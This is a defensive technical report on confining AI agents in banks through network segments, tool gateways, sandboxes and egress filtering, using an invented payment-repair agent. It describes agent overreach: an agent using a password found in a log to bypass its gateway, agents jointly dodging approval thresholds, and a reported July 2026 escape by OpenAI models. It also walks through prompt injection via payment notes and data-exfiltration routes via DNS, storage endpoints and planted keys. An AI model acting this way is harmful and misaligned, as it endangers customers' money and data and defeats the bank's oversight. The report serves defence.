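# Isolating AI agents in banks and trading firms with network segments, sandboxes and virtual desktops

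## What agents do in a bank and what isolation protects

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly picks an action, runs it through a tool and reads the result until it marks the task as done. All the major US banks were running agents in payments, wealth management and other corporate functions, according to a Reuters report that the Hindustan Times carried in November 2026. Isolating an agent means confining it so that it can reach only what its task requires, whatever the model does. Banks and trading firms mainly need to protect their core systems, which hold account balances, execute payments, or create and route trading orders. An agent with no connection to these systems would be safe but mostly useless, so the firm has to decide how narrow to make the connection and what controls to put around it.

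### The agent loop

From here on, this report uses the invented example of a bank that runs a payment-repair agent. The agent reads rejected payment messages, looks up customer records and proposes corrected messages.

Many large payment networks have moved to ISO 20022, a message standard with far more structured fields than the formats it replaced, and an address in the wrong format can be enough to stop a payment message from being processed automatically. Cognizant's *How banks can put an end to ISO 20022 payment reconciliation chaos* (2026), from a consultancy with an interest in the matter, gives an illustrative calculation for a bank that handles 1.6 million messages a day and must repair 0.1% of them. At $50 each, those 1,600 daily repairs would cost roughly $29 million a year.

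The invented agent has three tools. One fetches the next rejected message with the reason for its rejection, one looks up a customer's record, and one files a proposed correction in a queue for review. It has no tool that releases a payment. A run might go like this:

1. The program around the model sends it the bank's instructions, a description of the three tools and a request to clear the next item.
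2. The model writes out a request for the first tool. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text: a payment to a supplier in Newcastle, with no country code.
3. The model reads this and asks for the customer's record, which lists two suppliers with similar names, one in England and one in Australia.
4. The model compares the account details, settles on England and asks the filing tool to submit a corrected message.
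5. The tool confirms, the model writes that the item is finished, and the loop ends.

Nobody programmed the comparison in step 4. The model's next action depends on text it has just read. If the record had listed a single supplier, the model would probably have skipped the comparison, and if a note on the record had mentioned a change of address, it might have looked up something else. Ordinary bank software branches on conditions that a programmer wrote down, so a reviewer can read the code and list every system it will call. For an agent, the list depends on which systems its tools, passwords and network routes allow it to reach.

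Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*, a supplier's case study, describes how the payments team at BNY, the New York custody bank, moved from scripted bots to an AI agent for correcting payments. The bots followed a script through every screen, but the scripts kept breaking on the bank's mix of mainframes and web pages, and maintaining them took up the time they were meant to save. The agent reads a vendor's address, calls a mapping service to work out which York it refers to, validates the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. Because the agent is flexible enough to work without a script, the reviewer has no script to read.

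Testing makes up for only part of that loss. Naresh Raheja, a former official of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, told Reuters that deployed agents can behave in ways that testing did not reveal.

### How far banks have gone

BNY is the best documented case. It calls its agents "digital employees" and gives them logins and human managers. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reported that the bank had over 100 in October 2025. InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) reported 134 in February, alongside about 48,100 human staff, and Microsoft's case study, published in May, reported nearly 140.

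According to the case study, payment validations that used to take five or six minutes now clear in under 30 seconds, and open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%. These figures come from one of BNY's suppliers, which does not explain how BNY measured them. When clients ask why a transfer has not settled, another BNY agent pulls records from several systems and drafts a reply for a manager. A third looks for weaknesses in the bank's systems, writes a patch and asks a manager to approve it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*. All of these agents only make proposals, which a person accepts or rejects.

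There is less public information about agents elsewhere. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, writing for the consultancy Deloitte, mention that Wells Fargo is building custom agents with Google's tools and that PNC uses agents to speed up work on its mobile app. Reuters found banks testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews in case they have to shut an agent down, which implies that agents already do some of that work. JPMorgan Chase has begun a pilot of Smart Cash, a tool that forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to earn a better yield, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). Smart Cash has about the most direct control over money of any tool in these accounts, none of which describes an agent that places trades unsupervised.

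There is no good count of how many banks use agents. Goss and colleagues report that one in three financial institutions has budgeted for them. S&P Global's *AI and banking* cites a survey in which 54% of financial firms had deployed AI projects by January 2025, but that figure covers AI of every kind. The word "agent" is also used somewhat loosely. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* calls most current deployments "agentish at best", meaning a language model with standing instructions and a few tools. That is a fair correction to the marketing, but these simpler systems need isolation almost as much, because a model with two tools can do plenty of damage if one of them writes to the payments system.

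This report covers the agents a bank runs itself, which it cannot simply block. Banks treat customers' agents separately. Hong (2026) reported in *'You don't want rogue agents'* that JPMorgan blocks outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them.

### What an agent could damage

The ledger is the bank's record of what it owes to whom, so a false entry produces a false balance. Payment rails are the networks that carry money between banks, such as Fedwire in the United States, and money sent over them can be hard to recover. BNY alone moves $2.5 trillion in transactions a day, according to Microsoft. Order routing sends trading orders to exchanges and other venues, where a bad order can execute before anyone notices.

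Leaked customer data can cause harm even if no one alters it. An agent can leak records if it can read them and contact an outside address. Credentials, meaning passwords, keys and access tokens, matter because of the access they give. An agent that gets a payments clerk's password has the clerk's authority, and the logs will show the clerk's name. Banks are studying how to detect this, according to Reuters.

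Audit records also need protection, though they are easy to overlook because they hold no money. Investigators use them to reconstruct what an agent did and which systems it touched, and an agent that can edit its own log can destroy that evidence. Reuters reported that banks are separating activity records from their agents more firmly for this reason, along with passwords and critical security controls.

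### Manipulation, mistakes and overreach

An outsider can take control of an agent through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent reads. This works because the bank's instructions and the rejected payment message both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell commands from data, as American Banker's *OpenClaw AI creates shadow IT risks for banks* explains. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the user is the attacker, from indirect injection, where the attacker supplies the web page, email or file that the agent reads.

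Indirect injection is the main concern for a payments department. A payment message usually has room for a note from the payer, so anyone who can send the imaginary bank a payment that fails can use the note to write to its repair agent. An attacker might write that the beneficiary has changed banks and give a new account number.

Attacks of this kind have worked on real products. In mid-2025 researchers identified EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that let a crafted email make the assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user. Chhabra and colleagues also cite attacks that adapted to eight defences and succeeded about half the time. Those tests used models that are now old, so the rate is a poor guide to how current models would perform. Still, the developers of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, conceded in their security documentation in early 2026 that prompt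 injection "is not solved".

Agents also do harm without an attacker. An ambiguous request can override a standing rule, and a long history of exchanges can gradually shift what the model does. The repair agent might pick the wrong Newcastle. Goss and colleagues give the example of an agent that is supposed to resolve customers' cases quickly and does so by denying claims too aggressively. They also describe how one error can spread, as when an agent that checks customers' identities learns a false rule and passes its results to the agents that look for money laundering.

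Overreach differs from a mistake in that the agent understands the task but pursues it by means nobody authorised. Suppose the customer lookup is slow, and the repair agent finds a database password in an old log file and queries the database directly. This shortens the queue but breaches the bank's security. Goss and colleagues imagine a payment-routing agent that circumvents its limits, and a group of agents that together learn to avoid approval thresholds while each step still complies with policy. In a real incident in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which prompted banks to re-examine their own agents.

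### Why the designer assumes a hostile agent

A request to change a beneficiary's account number reaches the core system in the same format whether a fraudster planted the idea, the model misread a record, or the change was the quickest way to clear the queue. Designers cannot count on knowing which of these happened, so security engineers usually assume that an attacker chooses every action the agent takes, and ask what the attacker could then reach. This worst-case working assumption is not a claim about what the model is actually like.

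An agent that behaves well on average still needs isolation. Suppose a crafted payment note fools the agent only once in a thousand attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 63%, and a thousand tiny payments cost a fraudster very little. A missing network route blocks every attempt, unless someone has misconfigured the network or an attacker finds a flaw in the equipment.

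The bank insiders who spoke to Reuters did not go quite this far. One concluded that written instructions alone may not hold an agent back, and another said that banks now treat agents more like employees, with defined permissions and limits. American Banker likewise compares an agent that has its user's access to a rogue insider, a threat banks have long dealt with. The comparison is only partly useful, because the fear of dismissal or prosecution that restrains a clerk cannot be relied on to restrain an agent, which may also make hundreds of requests in the time the clerk makes one.

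A bank can assume that an agent is fully hostile and still use it. The designer chooses a set of permitted actions whose worst combination the bank can live with, then lets the agent work freely inside that set. This avoids putting a person at every step of the agent's work, which Goss and colleagues warn could cancel out the efficiency that justified using the agent. For the repair agent, the worst combination is many bad proposals plus the exposure of whatever customer records it can read, which is unpleasant but survivable. Isolation cannot catch errors in the proposals, such as a wrong country code filed through the permitted tool, so validation checks and people have to catch them.

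### The layers

The network is the outermost layer of isolation. The bank puts the agent in its own segment, a part of the network that can exchange traffic with other parts only where a rule allows. In a public cloud, the bank builds segments inside a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network whose addresses, routes and firewall rules the customer sets. The most important rules here govern egress, the traffic leaving the segment. The repair agent needs to reach the language model and its three tools, but it doesn't need a route to the open internet or the ledger. But network rules work mostly on addresses, so a permitted connection can still carry a stolen record.

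Inside the segment, the agent runs on a machine, and the execution environment limits what it can do there. Sandbox is the general term for an environment that limits what a program can read, change and contact. A container is a group of processes that have a restricted view of the machine and share the host's operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel, made to start quickly and run one workload. This layer matters most for agents that write and run code, since they can produce programs that nobody at the bank has read.

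Bankers will also know the word "sandbox" from regulatory sandboxes, supervised schemes in which a firm tries out a product under agreed conditions. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs one, and the EU's AI Act provides for others. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) compares regulatory sandboxes with technical ones and points out that regulatory sandboxes produce approvals, plans and reports, and cannot by themselves validate the technology. A bank could take an agent through such a scheme while the agent had unrestricted access to a production server. From here on, "sandbox" has only the technical meaning.

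Some older bank systems have no interface for programs and can only be used through a screen. To let an agent use them, a bank can give it a virtual desktop, which is a centrally managed computer in a data centre. The agent receives pictures of the screen and sends back clicks and keystrokes, and the bank controls which applications the desktop contains. The weak point is the logged-in account, because the agent can do anything on the screen that the account can do.

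Every request an agent makes to another system passes through the tool gateway, which checks, limits and records it. The gateway can store the passwords for core systems so that the agent never sees them, and it can delay a request until a person approves it. It can also examine what a request would do, which a network rule generally cannot. The imaginary bank could set its gateway to refuse any correction that changes more than the address fields. This would block the new account number from the forged note, but not an address correction that names the wrong Newcastle.

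## Separating agents on the network

A bank that wants to keep an agent away from its core systems has to know every route between them, including indirect ones. In a public cloud, routes and firewall rules are all settings, so an engineer can list and check them but can also easily open a route by accident.

### The parts of a cloud network

The bank divides a VPC's block of private addresses into subnets, each a range of addresses in one of the cloud provider's data-centre zones. A program connects to a subnet through a network interface, a virtual network card with one of the subnet's addresses. The subnet's route table lists ranges of destination addresses and where to send traffic for each.

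A security group is a set of firewall rules that controls which connections a network interface can open and which it accepts. A rule can name another security group instead of an address, so a rule that accepts connections from the agents' group keeps working when an agent's address changes. Security groups also track open connections and let replies through without a separate rule.

A private endpoint gives a cloud service, such as file storage, an address inside the VPC, so traffic to that service stays off the public internet. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), machines with private addresses reach the internet through a NAT gateway, which replaces those addresses with a public one, and an internet gateway, which connects the VPC to the internet. If a VPC has neither gateway, and no link to another network that has them, its machines cannot open connections to the internet, even if their security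 groups allow it.

### Following one packet to a database

Suppose the invented bank let its payment-repair agent query the customer database directly. With the security groups that AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* recommends for a MySQL database, and with made-up addresses, the first packet would travel like this:

1. The agent's program looks up the database's name and gets the address 10.0.2.30.
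2. The program, whose own address is 10.0.1.20, sends a packet to 10.0.2.30 on port 3306, the usual port for MySQL.
3. The agent's security group has an outbound rule for that port and the database's group, so the packet can leave.
4. The route table has an entry for 10.0.0.0/16, the whole VPC, which keeps the packet inside and delivers it to the database's subnet.
5. The database's security group has an inbound rule that accepts port 3306 from the agent's group, so the packet arrives.
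6. The database checks the agent's password and runs the query. The reply needs no rule of its own.

A packet sent to an outside address would fail at step 3. If someone had loosened that rule, the packet would still fail at step 4, as long as the route table had no route to the internet.

These rules don't inspect the query. If they let the agent request one customer's record, they also let it request every record the bank holds, because both requests use the same addresses and port. The bank would do better to remove this connection and make the agent go through the tool gateway.

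### Isolation as a property of a graph

Isolation can be defined exactly by drawing the network as a graph. Each machine or service is a point, and an arrow runs from X to Y if X can send Y something that Y acts on. The agents are isolated if every path from an agent to a core system or the customer database passes through the tool gateway.

The bank can test this by deleting g and following the remaining arrows from each agent. If they still lead to a member of C, the bank has a bypass. The direct database connection fails the test because its path is a single arrow with no gateway on it.

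*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) uses the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that all traffic pass through the point that enforces network policy. It proposes a design that meets this requirement on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. The agent has no route to the interface that controls the machines. Instead, tool servers behind a gateway hold the passwords and make the changes. The paper reports no measurements to show that the design works. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) takes the same requirement from earlier research on company networks, which held that a network policy doesn't work without it.

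A bypass through a shared service can be much harder to spot than a direct connection. For example, the repair agent might save its working files in a storage bucket that a nightly job also reads to post adjustments to the ledger. The agent never connects to the ledger, but it can write a file that the job will post there without going through the gateway. Message queues, password stores and the systems that install new software can create the same kind of link, so the bank has to include every service that its agents share with anything else when it looks for bypasses.

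Network researchers studied a version of this problem before today's AI agents existed. *Verifying Reachability in Networks with Mutable Datapaths* (Panda, Lahav and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for proving that one machine cannot reach another in networks with caches and firewalls, whose behaviour depends on earlier traffic. A cache can send a machine content from a server that the machine is not allowed to contact, so the paper defines isolation for content as well as for packets. The method translates the network into logical formulas and searches for any sequence of events that would break the rule. Checking arbitrary rules in such networks is undecidable, so the method covers only questions about which machines can reach each other and which devices the traffic must cross.

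AWS sells a simpler checker, described in *What is Network Access Analyzer?*, that searches a network's settings for the kinds of path a customer specifies, minus any exceptions. *Example Network Access Scopes in Network Access Analyzer* includes a query for traffic between two subnets that should be separate and another for inbound traffic that gets around a firewall. A bank could run the first query on its agents' subnet and its core systems' subnet. Any path it found would bypass the tool gateway, because the gateway ends the agent's connection and opens a new one instead of passing packets through.

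An empty result does not prove that no path exists. According to AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026), the tool leaves out paths that involve other accounts or regions, cross the internet, or use Direct Connect, AWS's private line to a customer's own data centre. If a bank keeps its ledger in that data centre, the tool would not report a path to it over Direct Connect. The tool also ignores the rules inside network firewalls, so it can report paths that a firewall blocks. Because it traces only network paths, it cannot find the route through the shared bucket. To find that route, someone at the bank has to list what each service reads and who can write to each source.

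### Four ways to connect an agent on AWS

AgentCore Runtime is an AWS service that hosts customers' agents. AWS's *Network connectivity patterns for agents deployed on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* describes four ways to connect these agents, each stricter than the last.

| Pattern | How requests reach the agent | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public endpoint (the default) | Over the internet, with a check of the caller's credentials | Public addresses, over the internet |
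| 2. VPC connection | Same as pattern 1 | Private systems, through interfaces in the bank's subnets, and the internet if the subnets have a route to a NAT gateway |
| 3. Restricted callers | Only from VPCs, private endpoints or addresses on the bank's list | Same as pattern 2 |
| 4. Isolated VPC | Only from inside the bank's network, through a private endpoint | Private systems, and AWS services for which the bank has created endpoints |

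Connecting an agent to a VPC changes how the agent reaches other systems, but callers can still reach the agent through its public endpoint. They need valid credentials, but anyone who steals those credentials can use them from anywhere. A thief could therefore send requests directly to the repair agent, without having to forge a payment note.

To close the endpoint, the bank adds a resource-based policy, a set of conditions that AWS checks before it passes a request to the agent. AWS rejects requests from any network the policy doesn't list. The bank's own programs can call the agent through a private endpoint, which keeps their traffic off the internet.

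AgentCore places network interfaces in the bank's subnets, and agents with the same subnets and security groups share them. If the repair agent and a marketing agent have identical settings, traffic from both reaches the tool gateway through the same interfaces and under the same security group, so any network rule added for one agent applies to both. Giving each agent its own security group prevents this. AWS also warns that an interface can remain for up to eight hours after the customer deletes an agent, so a list of interfaces does not reliably show which agents still exist.

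A developer may accept the default and create a public agent. The bank can prevent this with permission rules. AWS's *Use IAM condition keys with AgentCore Runtime and built-in tools VPC settings* gives example rules that reject any new agent without a VPC, or with subnets and security groups outside an approved list.

The isolated VPC has no route to the internet, but the agent needs some AWS services to start. The bank has to create endpoints for the registry that supplies the agent's container image, the S3 storage service that holds the image's layers, and the service that collects logs. It also needs endpoints for the model, if AWS hosts it, and for anything else the agent calls. The agent is cut off from the public internet but can still reach these services, although AWS describes the result as complete isolation.

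The storage endpoint is the weak point because S3 serves every AWS customer. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* explains that a compromised program can copy data through the endpoint into a bucket in somebody else's account. The stolen records never cross the internet, so an internet firewall cannot stop them. The post recommends an endpoint policy that blocks access to buckets outside the customer's own organisation. AWS's configuration guide has a stricter policy that allows only reads, and only from the bucket that holds image layers. The repair agent never needs to write to storage, so the bank can use the stricter policy.

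The log endpoint also needs a policy that accepts only the bank's own identities. Without one, an attacker could put access keys for their own AWS account in a payment note, and the agent could use those keys to write customer records into the attacker's logs.

AgentCore's built-in browser tool requires internet access, so it does not work in an isolated VPC. Its built-in Code Interpreter, which runs code that the agent has written, has a "sandbox" mode that can still reach S3, according to AWS. AWS's automatic compliance rule *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* fails any interpreter in sandbox or public mode. Sandbox mode also permits name lookups, which AWS called intended behaviour when researchers objected, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*. A bank should choose VPC mode for interpreters that handle customer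 data.

### Azure and Google

Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud have the same basic parts as Amazon's cloud, including private endpoints for their hosted models. Podala Narasimha compares the three companies' Kubernetes services, but a bank runs the agent's containers itself on those services, so the comparison applies only loosely to AgentCore.

Azure, Google and AWS differ mainly in their support for rules that allow traffic by host name. Azure offers them for an extra charge, and Microsoft notes that performance may suffer above roughly 1,000 requests a second from one pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs. Google also offers them, with a limit of 50 addresses for each name. AWS's own network rules for Kubernetes do not support host names, so the customer has to install other software or send all traffic through a proxy. Google also offers VPC Service Controls, a perimeter around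 its cloud services that limits where data can go even when the caller has valid credentials. AWS's endpoint policies address much the same problem.

### Controlling what leaves

The graph can also show how data could leak, if an arrow from X to Y means that X can pass data to Y. Every path from the customer records to the outside world should then cross a control on outgoing data. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that only some of the agents it surveyed had even basic network filtering, such as a list of approved web addresses. A hostile agent might also be able to switch off a filter in its own software, so the bank needs controls in the network.

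The starting point is **default deny**, in which the bank blocks all outgoing traffic except to the destinations the agent needs. AWS observes that companies often leave outgoing traffic open because closing it may break an application. Like any control over connections, default deny can keep an agent from reaching an unapproved service but, as Tran and colleagues point out, cannot stop it from sending too much information to an approved one.

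**Allowing by address** suits the bank's own systems, whose addresses rarely change. Outside services are harder to allow this way. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for healthcare agents in which each type of agent has its own list of permitted destinations, identified by name. The addresses behind those names keep changing, so operators have to update their rules regularly or buy software that does it. An address rule also can't distinguish between websites that share an address, as many on the same content delivery network do.

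**Allowing by host name** avoids the updates. When a program opens an encrypted web connection, it normally sends the site's name in readable form, and a firewall can check the name against a list without decrypting anything. AWS's *Simplifying policy management with URL and Domain Category filtering* describes a variant that works with whole categories of sites. But the program supplies the name itself, so a hostile agent can send an approved name while connecting to a different address. AWS (2025) announced a proxy designed partly to counter this, initially as a preview. Some newer connections encrypt the name too, and AWS's firewall resets them, which is safe but can break legitimate traffic.

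A rule that allows a host name also allows everything on that host. In *Caging the Agents*, one group of agents may contact hooks.slack.com to post messages to the workplace chat service Slack. That host receives messages for every Slack customer, and an attacker can open an account, so an agent could still send data to the attacker. The paper claims that its rules stop an agent from reaching arbitrary webhooks, which are web addresses that accept automated messages, but this rule only reduces the number it can reach.

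**An inspecting proxy** decrypts the traffic, checks it and encrypts it again before sending it on, so its rules can cover the full web address, the type of request and the content. For Slack, the bank could permit only its own webhook. The proxy still cannot detect a secret that the agent has disguised, for example by encrypting account numbers before sending them or by spelling them out in the wording of a harmless-looking search. It also handles a great deal of confidential traffic in readable form, which makes it a target for attackers.

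**DNS filtering** blocks a way to leak data that firewalls often miss. DNS is the system that turns host names into addresses. When the bank's resolver has no answer for a name, it forwards the query to the server responsible for that name, and an attacker can run such a server. If the agent looks up a name that begins with a customer's account number and ends with the attacker's domain, the attacker receives the account number in the query. On AWS, this works even from a VPC with no internet gateway, because AWS's resolver forwards the query, and these lookups do not pass through the network firewall. A DNS filter prevents this by resolving only approved names.

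A DNS filter doesn't stop a program that already has an address, because the program doesn't need to look anything up. AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design for coding agents, has this gap. Its security group permits encrypted web traffic to any address and its DNS filter restricts only names, so an agent can get out by connecting straight to a numerical address. AWS calls the gap acceptable if the worry is a confused agent, but not if it is a sophisticated adversary. This is a reason for banks that design for a hostile agent to change the sample before using it.

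The same sample has other settings that a bank might want to change:

- The filter starts in a mode that only logs unapproved lookups. AWS suggests one or two weeks of this before blocking begins, but someone has to remember to make the switch.
- If the filter breaks down, lookups go through unchecked, so that an outage does not kill agents in the middle of a long job. A bank may prefer the job to fail.
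- The list of approved names includes everything under amazonaws.com, which covers other customers' storage as well as the bank's.
- All agents in the VPC share one list, so a name that one agent needs is available to all of them.

**Internal package mirrors** let agents that write code install the software packages they often need without a route to the internet. A mirror is a copy, inside the bank's network, of packages from a public collection such as PyPI, which serves Python programmers. It does not detect malicious packages, so it will supply any that the bank copied without checking. Some mirrors also fetch missing packages from outside when an agent requests them. That gives the agent an indirect path to the internet, because the name of the requested package can carry data, just as a DNS lookup can. A mirror that holds only approved packages avoids creating this path.

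**Private access to the model** keeps prompts off the public internet. If the bank instead allows the model company's public host name, an attacker can plant a key for their own account with that company, and the agent can then send records to that account through the approved host name. An endpoint policy that accepts only the bank's identities prevents this, but no network control can determine what belongs in a prompt. Podala Narasimha counts the model connection among the remaining risks because everything the agent reads goes to the model's operator by design. The bank can only limit what the agent reads and agree with the operator on how that data is handled.

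### Separate accounts, separate VPCs or segments in one VPC

A bank can put its agents in a subnet next to its core systems, in their own VPC, or in a separate cloud account with its own VPC. The options differ mainly in how many mistakes the bank would have to make before an agent could reach the ledger.

Inside one VPC, the route table connects all the subnets, as in step 4 of the packet's journey. Only firewall rules keep the agent away from the ledger, and one careless change to the ledger's security group could let it in. Two VPCs have no route between them until someone creates one, so connecting them by accident requires both a mistaken route and a mistaken firewall rule. Putting the agents in a separate account also divides the administrators' permissions, so an attacker who obtains an administrator's password for that account still cannot edit the rules around the ledger.

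A separate VPC also allows tighter settings. In AWS's sample design, the VPC has no internet gateway, and one DNS filter applies to everything in it. If the repair agent shares a VPC with an agent that browses the web, both have to use the same DNS list, and the VPC needs a way out to the internet.

Separation has drawbacks too, including more networks and rules to maintain. Large companies often connect their VPCs through a hub, which AWS recommends so that all internet traffic passes through one firewall. The hub's route tables control which VPCs can exchange traffic, so an error in them can undo the separation. The path checker is also less useful because it does not follow paths into other accounts.

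For an agent that handles payments, a separate cloud account is probably worth the work. The bank can give the agents access to the tool gateway through a private endpoint that reaches only that service, so it doesn't have to connect the agents' VPC to the core systems. Inside the VPC, a security group for each agent keeps the agents apart.

### Allowed and denied flows for the repair agent

The table shows how this applies to the invented bank. The repair agent runs in its own account and VPC, the tool gateway has a separate VPC, and the core systems and customer database share a third.

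| From | To | Rule | How the network enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's payments software | Agent | Allow | The agent's resource policy accepts the bank's private endpoint |
| Internet | Agent | Deny | The resource policy refuses every other source |
| Agent | Tool gateway | Allow | A private endpoint leads only to the gateway |
| Agent | Language model | Allow | A private endpoint accepts only the bank's identities |
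| Agent | Image registry and its storage | Allow, read only | Endpoint policies name the agent's image and the bucket of image layers |
| Agent | Log service | Allow, new entries only | An endpoint policy names the bank's own log |
| Agent | DNS resolver | Allow for the services above | A DNS filter blocks all other names |
| Agent | Customer database | Deny | The VPCs have no route between them |
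| Agent | Ledger and payment systems | Deny | The VPCs have no route between them |
| Agent | Other agents | Deny | No security group has a rule for it |
| Agent | Internet | Deny | The VPC has no NAT gateway or internet gateway |
| Tool gateway | Rejected-payment queue and customer database | Allow | Security groups open one port for each |
| Tool gateway | Correction queue | Allow | Security groups open one port |
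| Tool gateway | Ledger and payment release | Deny | No security group has a rule for it |

The last row follows from the agent's job. The agent only proposes corrections, so its gateway does not need to reach the system that releases payments. If the bank later runs an agent that needs the ledger, it should give that agent a separate gateway, because adding the connection to this one would also give the repair agent a path to the ledger.

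The bank should test the denied rows by attempting those connections. AWS suggests checking an agent's internet access by having its code tool fetch a public website, and the bank can run the same test to confirm that the fetch fails. It can then have the agent try to connect to a numerical IP address, look up an unapproved domain name and copy data to an outside storage bucket. Once the agent is in service, the network's logs can record rejected connections as well as accepted ones. The repair agent has no legitimate reason to contact the ledger, so even one rejected attempt to do so deserves an investigation.

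## Containers, user-space kernels and microVMs

Network rules limit where the repair agent can connect, but not what it does on its own machine. Suppose the invented bank gives the agent a fourth tool for running short Python scripts that it writes to fix badly formatted messages. An attacker who gained control of the agent through a payment note could then run any program on that machine, search its files for passwords and attack anything else running there.

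### How Linux builds a container

Linux has no single "container" feature. A container is one or more ordinary processes that start under several separate restrictions, all of which the kernel enforces. A process can do calculations in its own memory without help, but it has to ask the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data. Each of these requests is a system call. To run the agent's script in a container, a program known as a container runtime does roughly the following:

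1. It unpacks an image, which is a bundle containing Python and the other files the script needs, and makes this the only file system the script can open.
2. It creates **namespaces**, which give the script its own version of certain system resources. In its own process namespace, the script can list only the processes in its container. In its own network namespace, it has its own network interfaces and ports.
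3. It sets up **control groups**, which cap the processor time and memory that the script can use. A script that loops forever then slows itself down but not its neighbours.
4. It **drops privileges**. Linux divides the powers of the administrator account into around 40 capabilities, such as changing network settings. The runtime removes them and starts the script as an ordinary user.
5. It installs a **system-call filter**, a list of the system calls the script can make. The kernel refuses all others.

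Each restriction is a setting that someone can leave out. If a developer starts the container with full administrator powers, or shares one of the host's system folders with it, an attacker may be able to escape it without exploiting a bug in Linux. Podala Narasimha recommends Kubernetes' "restricted" security profile, which rejects containers with either setting.

### The shared kernel

A single bug in the shared kernel can let a process escape every restriction at once, because the kernel enforces them all. The system-call filter makes this less likely by blocking access to some kernel code, but even a simple Python script needs many system calls, and each one runs kernel code with full control of the machine.

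According to Superuser, a publication of the foundation that hosts the rival Kata Containers project, an attacker who escapes a container reaches the host's kernel and can then look for other programs in the cluster, move to other machines and attack the software that controls them all.

If the repair agent's container and the tool gateway ran on the same machine, an attacker who exploited a kernel bug could bypass the network separation by reading the gateway's passwords from its memory. Firewall rules would not stop the attack because it would never cross the network. A bank that uses ordinary containers should at least keep its agents on different machines from the gateway and anything else that holds passwords.

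### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source project that began at Google, adds another kernel between the container and the host. Its main component, the Sentry, does a kernel's work for the script but runs on the host as an ordinary program. When the script tries to open a file, gVisor intercepts the system call and the Sentry handles it. The Sentry may then make a system call of its own to the host, from a limited set, but it does not pass the script's calls through, according to gVisor.

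The Sentry is written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel exploits. gVisor's *Security Model* describes the project's purpose as extra defence against untrusted programs that exploit kernel bugs. An attacker would normally need one flaw in the Sentry and another in the part of the host kernel that the Sentry can reach.

The Sentry reproduces a large part of Linux, so it can have bugs of its own. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026), which proposes a stricter form of isolation, cites earlier work that found vulnerabilities in gVisor's network code. Programs that make many system calls can also run more slowly under gVisor.

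### Kata Containers and Firecracker

A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, the guest kernel. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, starts the virtual machine and imitates the devices it needs, such as a disk and a network card. The script's system calls go to the guest kernel instead of the host's. An attacker then has to break out of the virtual machine monitor to reach the host (Prasakis, 2026, *SideKernel*).

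Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor for microVMs. It emulates very few devices, so an attacker has less code to attack. AWS uses it to run customers' code in Lambda and Fargate, according to Prasakis. Kata Containers sits a layer above the monitor and wraps a small virtual machine so that Kubernetes can manage it like a group of containers. It can use several monitors, including Firecracker.

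A bank's choice may depend on its cloud provider. Podala Narasimha notes that Google's Kubernetes service includes managed gVisor and Microsoft's includes managed Kata. Amazon's had neither in late 2026, so a bank using it has to install and patch the isolation software itself or use a separate hosted service such as AgentCore.

### What an attacker would have to defeat

| Design | What handles the script's system calls | What stands between the script and the host |
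|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | The restrictions, which one kernel flaw or a bad setting can defeat |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry, then the part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can reach |
| Kata Containers | A guest kernel | The guest kernel, then the virtual machine monitor and the host's virtualisation code |
| Firecracker | A guest kernel | The same as for Kata, with a monitor that imitates few devices |

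The guest kernel may do little to contain an agent, because some products give the agent administrator powers inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine monitor then has to contain the agent alone.

The table compares designs, not finished products. Prasakis argues that microVMs isolate better than containers but adds that security also depends on how well a product implements its design. Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases in which agents escaped both containers and virtual machines through bugs and bad settings.

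A strong boundary also doesn't protect anything the bank shares across it. Docker sells a product that gives coding agents full control inside microVMs. The microVM protects the rest of the host, but if a developer shares a working folder directly, the agent can change the original files in it.

The repair agent's connection to the tool gateway raises the same problem, because a script running in the agent's own sandbox can use it to file false corrections without escaping. The bank should therefore run scripts in a second sandbox that has no network connection, receives a message to parse and returns the result. According to AWS, each session of AgentCore's code tool has its own microVM, so the bank only has to give the tool stricter network settings than the agent.

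A carefully restricted container on a dedicated machine may be enough for an agent that only calls fixed tools. An agent that runs its own code gives an attacker a much easier way to try kernel exploits, so it should run in gVisor or a microVM.

### From start to destruction

Isolation in time matters too. An agent's session should start from a known state and leave nothing behind for the next one. Podala Narasimha gives an example configuration for a sandbox that runs generated code, and a bank could apply most of it to the repair agent's scripts:

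- **Fixed image.** The configuration identifies the image by a hash of its contents, so nobody can substitute a different image under the same name.
- **No stored credentials.** Kubernetes normally puts an access token for its control interface into every container. The configuration turns this off.
- **Read-only system files.** The script can write only to one scratch folder of about half a gigabyte, so an attacker can't replace Python with an altered copy.
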